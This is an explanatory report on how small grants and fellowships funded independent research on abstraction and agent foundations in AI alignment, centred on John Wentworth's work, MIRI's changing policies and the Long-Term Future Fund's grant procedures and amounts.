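# How independent researchers, fellowships and small grants sustained research on abstraction in AI alignment theory

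## What the research was about and why it needed outside money

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Most alignment researchers study and train existing models. A smaller group works on agent foundations. They look for a mathematical account of what agents, goals and world models are, because they think nobody can reliably aim a very capable system at a goal without knowing what a goal is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, began this line of work and published its first agenda for it in 2014.

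From 2019, some alignment researchers began to study abstraction, the problem of why different minds might summarise the world in the same concepts. Many of them had no employer and lived on grants. They posted their plans and results on public web forums. The public record covers John Wentworth, a former data scientist, in much more detail than any of the others.

### Agents inside the world

The usual mathematical model of an agent separates it from its environment, as a chess program is separate from the board. Moves pass between the two, but nothing on the board can alter the program. A theorist can write the environment as a function from actions to outcomes, and the agent picks the action with the best outcome.

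A real agent is part of the world it reasons about, a situation called "embedded agency". Demski and Garrabrant, who both worked at MIRI, surveyed the problems this causes in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An embedded agent has no function it can optimise from the outside. Its model of the world has to fit inside that world, so the model must leave things out (a computer storing a perfect map of its own building would need to store the map as well). The agent also has to reason about itself as a physical object, with parts that someone could modify and that might work against each other.

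Wentworth came to similar questions through biology. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview from May 2022, he described how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. The cell tracks whether the sugar concentration around it is rising. If so, it keeps swimming; if not, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists talk about this as gathering information and making decisions, but their models are equations for the behaviour of molecules, and no term in the equations corresponds to a goal or a picture of the world. Wentworth wanted a method for recovering the goal and the picture of the world from the equations. Researchers who study neural networks have the same difficulty, since they can read every number in a network and still not know what the numbers represent.

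### Abstraction and the gas in a box

Wentworth's standard example, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, is a gas in a sealed box. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules, and a complete description needs six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. If an observer measures all of these with tiny errors, each collision between two molecules multiplies the error in their velocities. The error grows exponentially, and the measurements soon become useless for predicting where any molecule will go.

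The total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box stay the same through the collisions. After the collisions, the observer's best forecast is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard statistical formula for molecular velocities, with those three values. A cleverer observer could not forecast any better, because the information is lost in the gas itself.

An abstraction, as these researchers use the word, is a summary of this sort. It keeps the information about a system that is relevant to distant parts of the world and drops the rest, where "distant" can mean later in time as well as further away. In symbols, let X be everything the observer has measured about the gas now, and Y something to predict about it much later. A summary f(X) is a good abstraction if

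P(Y | f(X)) ≈ P(Y | X),

which means that anyone who knows the summary gains almost nothing by also knowing the details. For the gas, f(X) is the list of energy, particle count and volume.

Those three numbers would be equally useful to a human, an alien or a machine. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader claim that many different minds, human or artificial, converge on largely the same abstractions of the same world. In the interview, Wentworth added that these shared abstractions are mostly the ones people already use, and that they mostly come from information that carries over a distance.

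One of Wentworth's arguments concerns how children learn words. A baby needs only one or two examples to learn "apple". If an image consists of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible images, and a learner with no prior idea of what counts as a concept would need about that many labelled examples to settle which ones contain apples. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about which groupings of things deserve a word, and natural abstractions would explain where those expectations come from. The argument shows that human learners have strong expectations, but it is weaker evidence that a machine would share them, since babies all have human brains. Wentworth granted in 2022 that his mathematics did not yet address which kinds of agent would converge. A commenter on the 2025 update raised the same issue, suggesting that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the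 architecture of the mind that holds them, and so may come much less naturally to an AI than to people.

If the hypothesis is true, alignment gets easier in at least two ways. Researchers could expect to find recognisable concepts inside a trained network, given good enough tools. They could also narrow the search for what people value, because people mostly care about things like trees and windows rather than fluctuations in quantum fields.

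The connection with embedded agency is more direct. Nothing in physics marks where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. Calling one part of the world the agent and the rest its environment already involves summarising a great many particles as one thing, so on Wentworth's view an agent is itself an abstraction. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that "agent" is also a word, yet nobody concludes that a theory of agents must wait for the philosophy of language. Wentworth partly agreed, since physicists made force and mass precise without a general theory of concepts, and the same might turn out to be possible for agency. He started with abstraction because researchers working directly on agency were not finding good definitions very quickly, and he thought his own work on abstraction was already producing results. This was a judgement about research strategy, and a reasonable person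 could have chosen differently.

### Selection theorems

The same researchers also studied the internal structure of agents. A selection theorem states what structure an agent must have if a process such as evolution, training or a market selects it for performing well. Wentworth proposed a research programme on such theorems in *Selection Theorems* (2021), using decision theory's existing coherence theorems as his main example.

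A person might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and pay a penny each time she swaps a drink for one she prefers. After three swaps she has her original drink and three pennies fewer. The coherence argument is that an agent that never accepts a sure loss of this kind acts as if it had a utility function. That is, it acts as if it scored every outcome, assigned every possibility a probability, and chose the action with the highest expected score. Selection is relevant because evolution and competition tend to weed out agents that waste resources.

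Wentworth's interest grew out of a case where the argument fails. Economists had already shown that an ideal financial market need not have a utility function, even though nobody can pump money out of it. In the example he gave on AXRP, the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. They may end up willing to exchange the shares one for one or two for one, depending on whether the trades along the way left more wealth with people who like Apple or people who like Google. The coherence theorems implicitly assume that preferences do not depend on how a system reached its current state. Much of the selection-theorem programme consists of applying known theorems to real systems, finding where they fail and changing the assumptions.

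### MIRI before and after 2018

MIRI was the obvious place for this research. Its researchers had developed logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted, as well as new theories of rational choice. They described their aim as "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense.

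Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of the institute's results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He argued that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders and that writing them up took time from research. Insights about alignment might also help other people build more powerful AI, and researchers who worried about this found themselves avoiding whole areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. Soares also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, to get criticism and to show donors what they were paying for, and it would lose collaboration with outside researchers working on the same problems. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), quoted Jack Clark, then policy director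 at OpenAI, who thought the step useful if only because others could observe the consequences.

The policy most affected a new set of projects involving software, while MIRI continued its work on embedded agency, partly in public. Demski and Garrabrant posted their survey as a paper in February 2019, three months after the announcement.

Five years later the agent foundations staff lost their place at MIRI. In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change, because its leaders had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. In its June 2024 newsletter, it announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of that month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, had sponsored the team but no longer expected such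 work to yield significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered keeping the team as a separate group, with MIRI handling its money and donors earmarking their gifts, but decided against it. A reader of the newsletter asked how Garrabrant, Demski and the others would support themselves.

Abram Demski gave a partial answer that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He had been out of work for a little over a month, had applied for grants but not yet received any, and had opened a page on Patreon, where readers could pay him directly. He had also grown critical of secrecy. He wrote that private research lacks the feedback public research gets, and his impression was that this slows it down considerably, which contradicts one of the reasons for the 2018 policy. This is one insider's judgement, but he had worked under the policy, while Soares in 2018 could only forecast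 its effects.

Not everyone left MIRI, and Longterm Wiki's copy of its staff page from spring 2026 still lists Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein under "Research". Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, launched a nonprofit called Sequent in June 2026. Two weeks later, Geoffrey Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it had been renamed Resolution. Jeremy Gillen later wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni had formed a team there, which intends to carry on in the spirit of the old MIRI group. The field therefore has an employer again, after roughly two years in which several of its best-known researchers had to find their own money.

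### Readers but no employer

Wentworth started out in that position. He left his data science job in late 2018, as he recounts in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), and tried several things over the following year before settling on alignment. He had no graduate degree. He had already been writing on LessWrong, a public forum linked to the Alignment Forum, which carries the more technical alignment work.

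In August 2019 Wentworth attended MIRI's summer fellows programme, a two-week retreat for mathematicians and programmers run jointly with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* advertised a grounding in MIRI's way of thinking and several days of research with MIRI staff. The organisers set aside 22 August for everyone to write for the Alignment Forum, and Pace (2019) collected the results in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019*. Wentworth wrote four of the posts, including one that extended MIRI's work on logical induction. The list also includes posts by Garrabrant and Demski.

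A commenter on an August 2019 grant round named Wentworth among the people they would most like to fund, based purely on his writing on LessWrong. In November, Oliver Habryka (2019), who helped decide grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, reported that MIRI researchers had been excited by the directions Wentworth proposed at the retreat, and that several top researchers had engaged with his posts.

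Wentworth worked outside MIRI in the sense that he was not on its payroll, but he trained with its staff, built on their results and argued with them in public. Gretta Duleba recalls in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that she ran MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half. In 2026 she began working full-time with Wentworth on natural abstractions.

No one was likely to pay Wentworth a salary for this research. MIRI was hiring in 2018, but mainly for projects it would not discuss, which did not suit a researcher who wanted to choose his own problems and publish. Universities were also a poor fit. Soares had complained that AI had no venue for results whose whole value was to make researchers a little less confused. The research also offered no product to sell. In 2021 Wentworth, who worked independently himself, presented independence as an advantage. He argued that when nobody has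 yet found the right way to frame the problems, the field needs people who are not committed to an existing organisation's strategy. He acknowledged that a researcher without a shared framework also has to spend a great deal of effort explaining the work before anyone will pay for it.

The money came from a few kinds of source. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of a grantmaking organisation called EA Funds, pools donations and makes mostly small grants to people and projects concerned with the long-term future. It gave Wentworth his first grant, of $30,000, in late 2019. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a philanthropic grant process that supports work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), including alignment theory. Readers can also pay a researcher directly, as Demski asked his to do. Large philanthropic funders mostly give to organisations, and in much larger amounts.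 In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution reported a single award several thousand times the size of Wentworth's first grant.

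## How a small grant was applied for and decided

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund judged alignment theory alongside very different projects. In the November 2019 round, when Wentworth won his first grant, they also funded a survey of antiviral drug development, a note-taking app and a work of fiction. Habryka (2019) gave the reasons for each grant in a few sentences. The records of other rounds are fuller, and together they show how an application led to a payment.

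### From the form to the payment

The fund asked applicants for little at the start. One of its calls for applications, *Long Term Future Fund application is closing this Friday*, suggested that an individual might spend a few months on an open problem in AI alignment and produce some blog posts or videos about it. Wentworth wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that each of his applications took about a day's attention and a decision typically came in about a month. Habryka told him that he wished people would "just pretend they're writing me an email" about their plans.

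Habryka (2019) described the next steps in a comment on the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 round. The managers put all the applications into a shared spreadsheet, with a column for each manager and adviser. Each person reviewed the applications mostly independently and entered a score from −5 to +5, or abstained because of a conflict of interest. The managers then held several video calls to discuss every application that at least one of them liked. Between calls they spoke to some applicants and contacted references, and Habryka worked through the harder disagreements one to one with colleagues. Scores changed a good deal during these discussions. By the end, almost every successful application had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

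Some managers disliked this method, and Habryka agreed that it encouraged too much consensus. It favoured projects that everyone found vaguely good, even if nobody was excited about them. Late in the review, the managers tried a new spreadsheet in which each of them suggested how to spend 15% and 45% of the budget. A grant in someone's 15% went ahead mostly on that person's judgement, unless a colleague vetoed it. For the rest, they added up everyone's 45% suggestions until the money ran out. They adopted this budget method, but it produced almost the same list as the scores had, with one grant added and one dropped. In that round, the voting rule seems to have mattered less than which applicants the managers felt able to assess.

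In the comments on the August 2019 round of the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), Habryka wrote that any manager could veto any recommendation. He also described how the managers handled conflicts of interest, which came up often because they knew many of the applicants. A manager with a tie to an applicant, or a colleague who suspected one, left a note in that applicant's row of the spreadsheet, and the others decided whether the manager should withdraw from voting. The public write-ups disclosed some of these ties. Alex Zhu, then a manager, recommended $23,000 for Stag Lynn, who was living with him at the time, and the fund published a second assessment by Habryka next to Zhu's.

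These practices were informal. A general policy at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that handled the fund's payments, covered only direct financial and professional relationships. In *Request for Feedback*, Habryka (2020) drafted a supplement that covered more kinds of relationship. By spring 2021 the write-ups included notes on who had stayed out of a decision.

CEA then checked that each recommended grant fitted its charitable purposes and that it could make the payment. The fund's minimum grant in 2019 was $10,000 because grants were expensive to process. Habryka roughly estimated that each one cost $2,000 in staff time and other expenses. One commenter found it odd that $10,000 was easier to get than $1,000, and worried that people would ask for more than they needed.

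The manager who was keenest on a grant usually wrote the public explanation for it, so the write-ups are arguments by supporters, although Habryka's contain plenty of doubts. He said he tried to give the reasons that had actually persuaded him, even when he could have found others that were easier to defend in public.

Several of these details are specific to 2019. The $10,000 minimum was gone by spring 2021, when the Long-Term Future Fund's report *May 2021* (2021) listed grants of $3,273 and $2,491. The report also describes a smaller regular team, joined by three temporary guest managers. The fund showed grantees its write-ups before publishing them and could refer people who wanted privacy to private donors.

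The Long-Term Future Fund's managers explained in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* that, by August 2023, one manager took charge of each application and scored it on the same −5 to +5 scale. Others could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and had reached 2.9 by August 2023, when money was short. The fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263, compared with roughly 100 applications and 23 recommended grants in April 2019. Asya Bergal, the departing chair, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* (2023) that the fund had not done a good job of staying fast and reliable as the number of applications grew. Wentworth's one-month wait dates from 2021, and later applicants could not count on a decision that quickly.

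### Three routes to a grant

Wentworth's guide includes his summary of how Habryka thought about applications for alignment research. To get a grant, someone usually needed one of three things:

- an application that clearly showed an understanding of the alignment problem and a real strategy for working on it
- a reference from someone the managers knew and trusted
- visible online work, such as LessWrong posts and comments, that showed the same understanding and strategy

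Wentworth warned that his advice was speculative and that nobody at the fund had endorsed it. But Habryka had given a similar account in April 2019, when he wrote that he often turned down plans that seemed good because he did not have time to assess the applicant. Referrals from people he trusted and good judgement in public discussions counted for a lot. He did not need to know the applicant personally, and he had never dealt directly with about six of the fourteen grantees he wrote up in that round.

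Wentworth expected online work to be a newcomer's main route to a grant. Few people could convince the managers with the form alone, because many wrote it like an academic grant proposal, and explaining a problem clearly is hard even for someone who understands it. Newcomers also tend not to know anyone the managers trust. But anyone can post on a public forum, and a manager who has followed the posts already knows something about the applicant. Readers' questions also taught writers how to explain their ideas, and some readers could eventually vouch for the work. Habryka was unusually likely to notice forum writing because he worked on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

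In the guide, Wentworth told applicants to begin with two questions he took from the mathematician Richard Hamming: what are the most important problems in your field, and how are you going to solve them? He guessed that a large majority of people who could answer both clearly got paid. He wanted applicants to publish both their strategy and the intuitions behind it, and to put examples before general explanations. He also advised them to use knowledge that other alignment researchers lacked, which in his case came from systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

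He presented the job as a good one. He was 29, chose his own problems and expected to make about $90,000 that year. He also said the fund complained that it had too few good projects to spend its money on.

Filling in the form took a day, a small part of the effort. Before applying, a researcher had to read the existing work, settle on a strategy, post about it and respond to criticism. Wentworth thought this would take a few months for someone with his 2018 background who knew from the start that they wanted to enter the field. He received a grant about a year after leaving his job. He suggested starting to write before quitting, which helps, but the route is still easier for people with savings or spare time.

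### The August 2019 thread

In 2019 it was not obvious that forum writing led to funding. The commenter on the August round who wanted to see Wentworth funded had noticed that most recipients of grants for independent alignment research, in that round and in April's, had little or no online presence. The commenter also named Steve Byrnes, Ofer G., Morgan Sinclaire and Evan Hubinger as promising LessWrong writers.

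The commenter suggested five explanations. Forum writers might not be applying. The people who worked in private might be better, or they might have better credentials, such as success in mathematics contests. The managers might be easier to persuade in person, or they might not follow online discussions closely.

A fund manager replied that few people of this kind had applied. The manager was most excited about people who discussed alignment online. Some existing grantees had come to the fund through Zhu's networking, which tended to select for slightly different qualities.

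Someone on the commenter's list other than Wentworth had applied in the previous round, and the fund had rejected the application. The applicant described it as fairly low-effort. It included no references, and the applicant had started posting publicly only two months before the exchange. The applicant also guessed that people who post online are slightly more likely to be isolated, since anyone with colleagues can get feedback by talking to them. If so, some of the people with the strongest reason to use the forums would also have nobody to write them a reference.

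Jan Kulveit, another commenter, questioned the premise. He wrote that most alignment researchers posted little or nothing on the forums, and that people who attended private research retreats or visited institutes such as MIRI were on average better than people who posted on LessWrong. He suspected that Habryka was, if anything, biased in favour of LessWrong contributors. But he agreed that the best of those contributors were not applying.

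The simple explanation fits Wentworth, at least, since the managers funded him in the next round. But his case doesn't show that posts were enough by themselves, because by then researchers from MIRI's retreat could also vouch for him. Hubinger, who was on the same list, joined the fund as a guest manager by spring 2021 and wrote the argument for Wentworth's grant in that round.

### Why the managers backed Wentworth

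Habryka gave three reasons for the $30,000 grant in November 2019, all about how other people had responded to Wentworth. MIRI researchers were already interested in him, as were the top researchers who replied to his forum posts, and several alignment researchers had given strong testimonials. Habryka called the forum discussion one of the main reasons for the grant. He did not discuss whether the project, a theory of abstraction tested against real-world systems, was likely to succeed. He may have considered this without recording his answer, since the managers had little time for write-ups that autumn.

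Daniel Demski (a different person from Abram Demski of the embedded agency survey) received the same amount in the same round for research on agent foundations. He had attended MIRI's summer programme in 2017 and 2018, and people he had worked with there gave positive testimonials. Habryka quoted part of his plan for a paper on the foundations of decision theory. The paper would start with an agent that has preferences about what to do in each possible world, and convert the preferences within each world into numerical utilities. It would then combine the worlds to derive a single set of probabilities and utilities for the agent. Demski expected to need fewer assumptions than the standard theory. Many decision theorists could have checked the mathematics, but far fewer people had a view on whether it would help with alignment.

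In spring 2021, Wentworth received $35,000 to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Hubinger, who worked at MIRI, found the project very exciting, partly because it might reveal how AI models work internally. It also built on his favourite of Wentworth's posts, "Alignment By Default", which argued that a trained model might use much the same concepts as people, and so turn out aligned without special effort. Hubinger did not expect the project to change his mind much about how likely that outcome was, but he thought the question was important for the field's strategy.

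He also pointed out that he, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski were very positive about Wentworth's work, and he considered MIRI researchers a good group to consult about agent foundations. Four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score, and one did not score it.

### Tenure for people who work alone

Hubinger wrote that he would have supported Wentworth even if the project had not excited him. He wanted researchers who had already done good work to have "a sort of tenure", so they could follow ideas they found exciting even if other people did not.

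Hubinger liked Wentworth's project, so he did not need the tenure argument to support it. The argument had more influence on another grant in the same round, $3,273 to David Reber, who wanted to build a working demonstration of a cautious AI agent that Michael Cohen had helped design. Hubinger suspected that the design's safety guarantees would fail in deep learning systems. But Cohen had a strong record and was excited about working with Reber, and Hubinger applied the tenure argument to their collaboration.

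Habryka had made a related choice in April 2019, when he recommended $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on ways to measure and limit an AI system's impact on its surroundings. Habryka thought such research very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems of alignment, but he admired how Turner worked. Turner had studied the relevant mathematics in public, asked for criticism early and quickly produced new results. The fund could therefore support research that its own managers doubted, which is useful in a field where nobody knows which approach is right. Even so, Habryka thought he would not have recommended the grant, or would have recommended less, if other researchers he trusted had not been excited about the work.

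Wentworth's funding was less secure than tenure, because he had to apply again when the money ran out. In a public question session, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) told donors that it was happy to renew grants for people making strong progress, but that the standard for renewals tended to be higher than for first grants. It was willing to fund work that would probably fail, but did not want to keep funding it once it clearly had failed.

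Adam Gleave, an AI researcher and one of the regular managers, was generally warier of independent work. He said in the same session that he thought it was hard for people to do great work independently, and that he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would be a good home for the applicant. He explained how he had applied this standard in spring 2021, when he supported a $60,000 grant for Adam Shimi to spend a year on alignment research. Shimi had research experience from his doctorate, spoke with Hubinger for about an hour a week, and wanted to join an organisation eventually.

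Daniel Eth, another guest manager in that round, warned that independent researchers may drift away from the questions that matter to their field, get too little feedback to improve, or find that few people read their results. He suggested sharing unfinished work more widely.

Wentworth was already doing that on the forums, so most of Eth's worries apply to him only weakly. He fits Gleave's standard less well because he had no doctorate and no plan to join an organisation. Gleave might still have supported him, but the fund did not publish how each manager voted.

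They disagreed partly about whether a forum can replace an employer. Gleave granted that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum helped, but he thought independent researchers were still much worse off than people working at an organisation, who have structure and mentorship. He said he would become more enthusiastic if independent researchers formed flourishing communities of their own. A participant in the session replied that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had had no mentors in the subject, and that these organisations had too few openings for everyone who could do the work. Bergal agreed about the openings and gave this as one reason she was keen to fund independent researchers.

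A fund can set a high bar for isolated work and still offer tenure if it applies the bar to researchers who don't yet have a record and offers tenure to those who have a good one. Records were hard to judge in agent foundations because there were few experiments to check and no agreed test of success, so the managers relied on other researchers' opinions.

### A small circle of referees

This reliance is the weakest part of the procedure. In April 2019, Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three people doing independent theoretical work on AI safety. He wrote that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with any of them, and that MIRI researchers would assess the results. One of the three had co-founded a company with Zhu and been its chief technology officer. The fund disclosed no such tie between Wentworth and a manager, but much of the support for him came from one institution,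 MIRI. He trained with MIRI researchers in 2019, and they recommended him that autumn. In 2021, a MIRI researcher argued for his next grant and cited two MIRI colleagues.

The referees may well have been right. Few other people knew the subject well enough to judge, and the managers took some care in deciding how far to trust praise. In August 2019, Habryka gave little weight to about sixty testimonials on a productivity coach's website because none of them mentioned anything negative. He preferred that another applicant had asked people to write to the fund anonymously. Such checks are a sensible way to detect flattery, but they don't reveal mistakes that all the referees share.

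The fund would also have had difficulty discovering such a mistake later. Grantees had to report how they had spent the money, and the managers reviewed past work closely when someone applied for a renewal. But the managers told donors in December 2020 that many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation. They had no formal practice of forecasting what a grant would achieve and comparing the forecast with the result. Habryka had tried forecasting in his work at LessWrong and found that a useful set of forecasts took him at least five to ten hours, about as long as Wentworth spent on a whole application.

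## Who was funded, for what and for how much

Between 2019 and 2025, funders awarded or recommended at least $553,000 for John Wentworth's research. Habryka reported the first award, the Long-Term Future Fund the second, and Bergal, Habryka and colleagues the third, in their report on late 2021. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the fourth, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the fifth.

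| Date | Funder | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund | $30,000 | Develop a theory of abstraction for embedded agents and check it quickly against real systems |
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $35,000 | Develop tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis |
| Late 2021 | A private funder, on the Long-Term Future Fund's recommendation | $50,000 | Six months' salary for general research |
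| September 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | $180,000 | One-year stipend for research in applications of natural abstraction |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $258,000 (recommended) | General support of research led by Wentworth |

The table is probably incomplete. The 2022 stipend covered one year, and the table lists no funding between autumn 2023 and the 2025 round. The report by Bergal and colleagues ends in April 2023, too early to include a renewal.

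For 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $258,000 for Wentworth alongside a $200,000 "speculation grant", its term for money it pays some applicants early. The $258,000 includes the $200,000, because the fund counts speculation grants towards its recommended totals. The fund also warned that some recommendations might never become grants, for practical reasons.

His pay rose steeply. The first grant came sixteen months before the second, so if he had no other income in that time, he lived on less than $2,000 a month. The late 2021 award came to about $8,300 a month, and the 2022 stipend was $15,000 a month. The two 2021 awards add up to $85,000, close to the $90,000 he expected to earn that year, although the second may have run into 2022.

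By 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund often offered stipends of about 70% of what someone would earn for similar work in industry, especially if the person was new and unproven, according to Caleb Parikh, one of its managers. At that rate, $180,000 would correspond to an industry salary of about $257,000. Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20% to 40% more than employees, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. The managers did not publish how they calculated Wentworth's stipend, and some grants also covered operating costs.

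### How the stated purposes changed

The purposes of the funding seem to follow a research project from theory to testing to application, and they also became broader. In 2019 Wentworth was funded to build a specific theory and had a method for doing so, while in 2025 he was funded to lead whatever research he chose.

Some of this wording had more to do with the funders' rules than with Wentworth's research. In late 2021 Evan Hubinger was happy to pay for open-ended work, but the managers thought "general research" might include things a charity could not fund, so they passed the application to a private funder. They did the same in that round with a $60,000 grant to Peter Hartree for independent study, because it is sometimes hard to prove that such study benefits the public. Bergal and colleagues said they intended to make grants like Wentworth's through EA Funds in future, so the problem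 may have been temporary. Still, an applicant in 2021 had a practical reason to name a project, even if the managers mainly wanted to support the person.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund described every award on its list as general support, including those to large policy organisations, so that wording is even less informative.

The subject of Wentworth's grants changed little. All three that the Long-Term Future Fund paid from its own money mention abstraction, and they cover almost three years. The funders did not use the terms of his grants to move him to a different topic.

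### Grants for related theory

People other than Wentworth also received money for foundational research over the same period. The next table covers their grants from the Long-Term Future Fund up to April 2023. Most entries come from the fund's own reports, but Alex Flint's grant, Vanessa Kosoy's first grant and the stated purpose of Alexander Turner's first grant come from Longterm Wiki, which copies the fund's records.

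| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Alexander Turner | $30,000 | A "Limited Agent Foundations" thesis on mild optimisation and corrigibility |
| November 2019 | Daniel Demski | $30,000 | Agent foundations, starting with a paper on decision theory |
| 2020 | Alexander Turner | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power over their environment |
| October 2020 | Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | AI alignment research |
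| April 2021 | Adam Shimi | $60,000 | A year of independent alignment research |
| April 2021 | Alexander Turner | $30,000 | Formalising the problem of avoiding side effects |
| July 2021 | Alex Flint | $80,000 | The nature of optimisation, knowledge and agency |
| Late 2021 | Adam Shimi | $17,355 | Extra money for productivity |
| May 2022 | Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin | $125,000 | The origins of modularity in neural networks |
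| August 2022 | Steve Petersen | $20,815 | Agency as a foundational issue for AI safety |
| September 2022 | David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi | $26,342 | Modularity, as a subproblem of selection theorems |
| October 2022 | Daniel Herrmann | $64,000 | Time away from teaching for a PhD on embedded agency |
| November 2022 | Matthias Georg Mayer | $24,000 | Finding meaningful concepts in computational systems |
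| November 2022 | Johannes C. Mayer | $24,000 | Turning intuitions about goals and wanting into formal concepts |
| January 2023 | Lucius Bushnaq | $72,560 | Formal definitions of modularity (two people) |
| February 2023 | Alex Altair | $8,000 | A framework for optimisation |
| February 2023 | Tamsin Leake | $30,000 | Formal alignment and agent foundations |
| March 2023 | Matt MacDermott | $24,000 | Agent foundations |
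| April 2023 | Vanessa Kosoy | $100,000 | Alignment through the mathematical theory of learning |
| April 2023 | Alfred Harwood | $11,000 | Geometric rationality and ergodicity economics, applied to decision theory and AI |
| April 2023 | Iván Godoy | $6,000 | Study focused on agent foundations, and a local group in Buenos Aires |
| April 2023 | Anonymous | $14,019 | Language models, agent foundations and alignment |

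A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off, and a mild optimiser pursues a goal without going to extremes. A modular system consists of parts that work mostly separately, as organs do in a body. Under their grant, Hahnemann and Ademi treat modularity as a selection-theorem problem because evolution and training both seem to produce it, and a theorem might explain when they do.

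Shimi planned to study what makes a system count as pursuing a goal, or goal-directedness. Adam Gleave, who recommended his first grant, doubted that anyone would find a formal definition everybody accepted, but thought the attempts could expose hidden assumptions. Shimi ran short of money during that grant, and the fund gave him the extra $17,355.

From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. Fifteen of the public grants, including Wentworth's, were for the kinds of theory in the table and totaled about $730,000, or 6% of the money paid out. Without the two Bushnaq grants for modularity in neural networks, which some readers would class as interpretability, the share falls to a little over 4%. Both percentages are approximate because they depend on short grant descriptions. Another 52 grantees, who received a total of $1.41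 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

Wentworth received about a quarter of that $730,000, a large grant by the fund's standards. Half of the public grants dated 2022 were for about $20,000 or less, and many of those paid for equipment, a course or a few months of study. Only two public awards to a single researcher in the whole period were larger than Wentworth's: $209,501 to John Burden for two years of technical safety research, and $220,000 to Turner.

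His grants were still a small part of the fund's spending. The first was about 6% of the money in its round. His share was down to 2% by spring 2021, and the $180,000 was 1.5% of what the fund paid between January 2022 and April 2023, because the fund had grown much faster than its support for him.

### Recipients who changed subject

Turner received at least as much from the fund as Wentworth did. After the three grants in the table, it gave him $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. In March 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team of five that he led, to study how to change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. A month later it awarded him the $220,000 for interpretability and for shard theory, which concerns how training produces an agent's values. The fund had not yet paid that grant when Bergal and colleagues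 wrote their report. His individual grants total $341,500.

Turner's first grant named agent foundations, while his last two were mostly for work on trained models. Habryka kept supporting him throughout, despite being unexcited about several of the directions Turner chose. So the fund let people move away from theory after paying them to work on it.

Two others moved the opposite way. In October 2022 Jeremy Gillen received $40,000 for six months' work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In March 2023 Kaarel Hänni and three colleagues received $167,480 to continue a project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. By 2026 Gillen and Hänni were both on the new agent foundations team at Resolution. The table omits both grants because their descriptions don't mention the subject. A count based on descriptions therefore misses some of the money that kept future theorists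 in the field.

Kosoy had unusually long support. Her 2023 grant paid half her stipend for two years, and MIRI paid the other half. Habryka had engaged relatively little with her main research and relied mainly on references. The work was technically dense, and he had not found anyone else who could explain it to him fairly simply.

### Growth, then a shortage of money

In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund was growing quickly and needed more money, although Wentworth had heard people there complain about a lack of good projects. That spring the fund expected to spend $3 million to $8 million over the year, compared with $1.4 million in 2020. It asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that the fund had received $675,000 through that process from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Two large institutional grants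 followed at the end of the year, and Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, expected it to depend mainly on big donors from then on.

By 2022 one donor, Open Philanthropy, where Bergal worked, provided about 45% of the fund's money. Money then became scarce across the field. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to work on the long-term future, collapsed in November 2022. Meanwhile, applications to the fund rose from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

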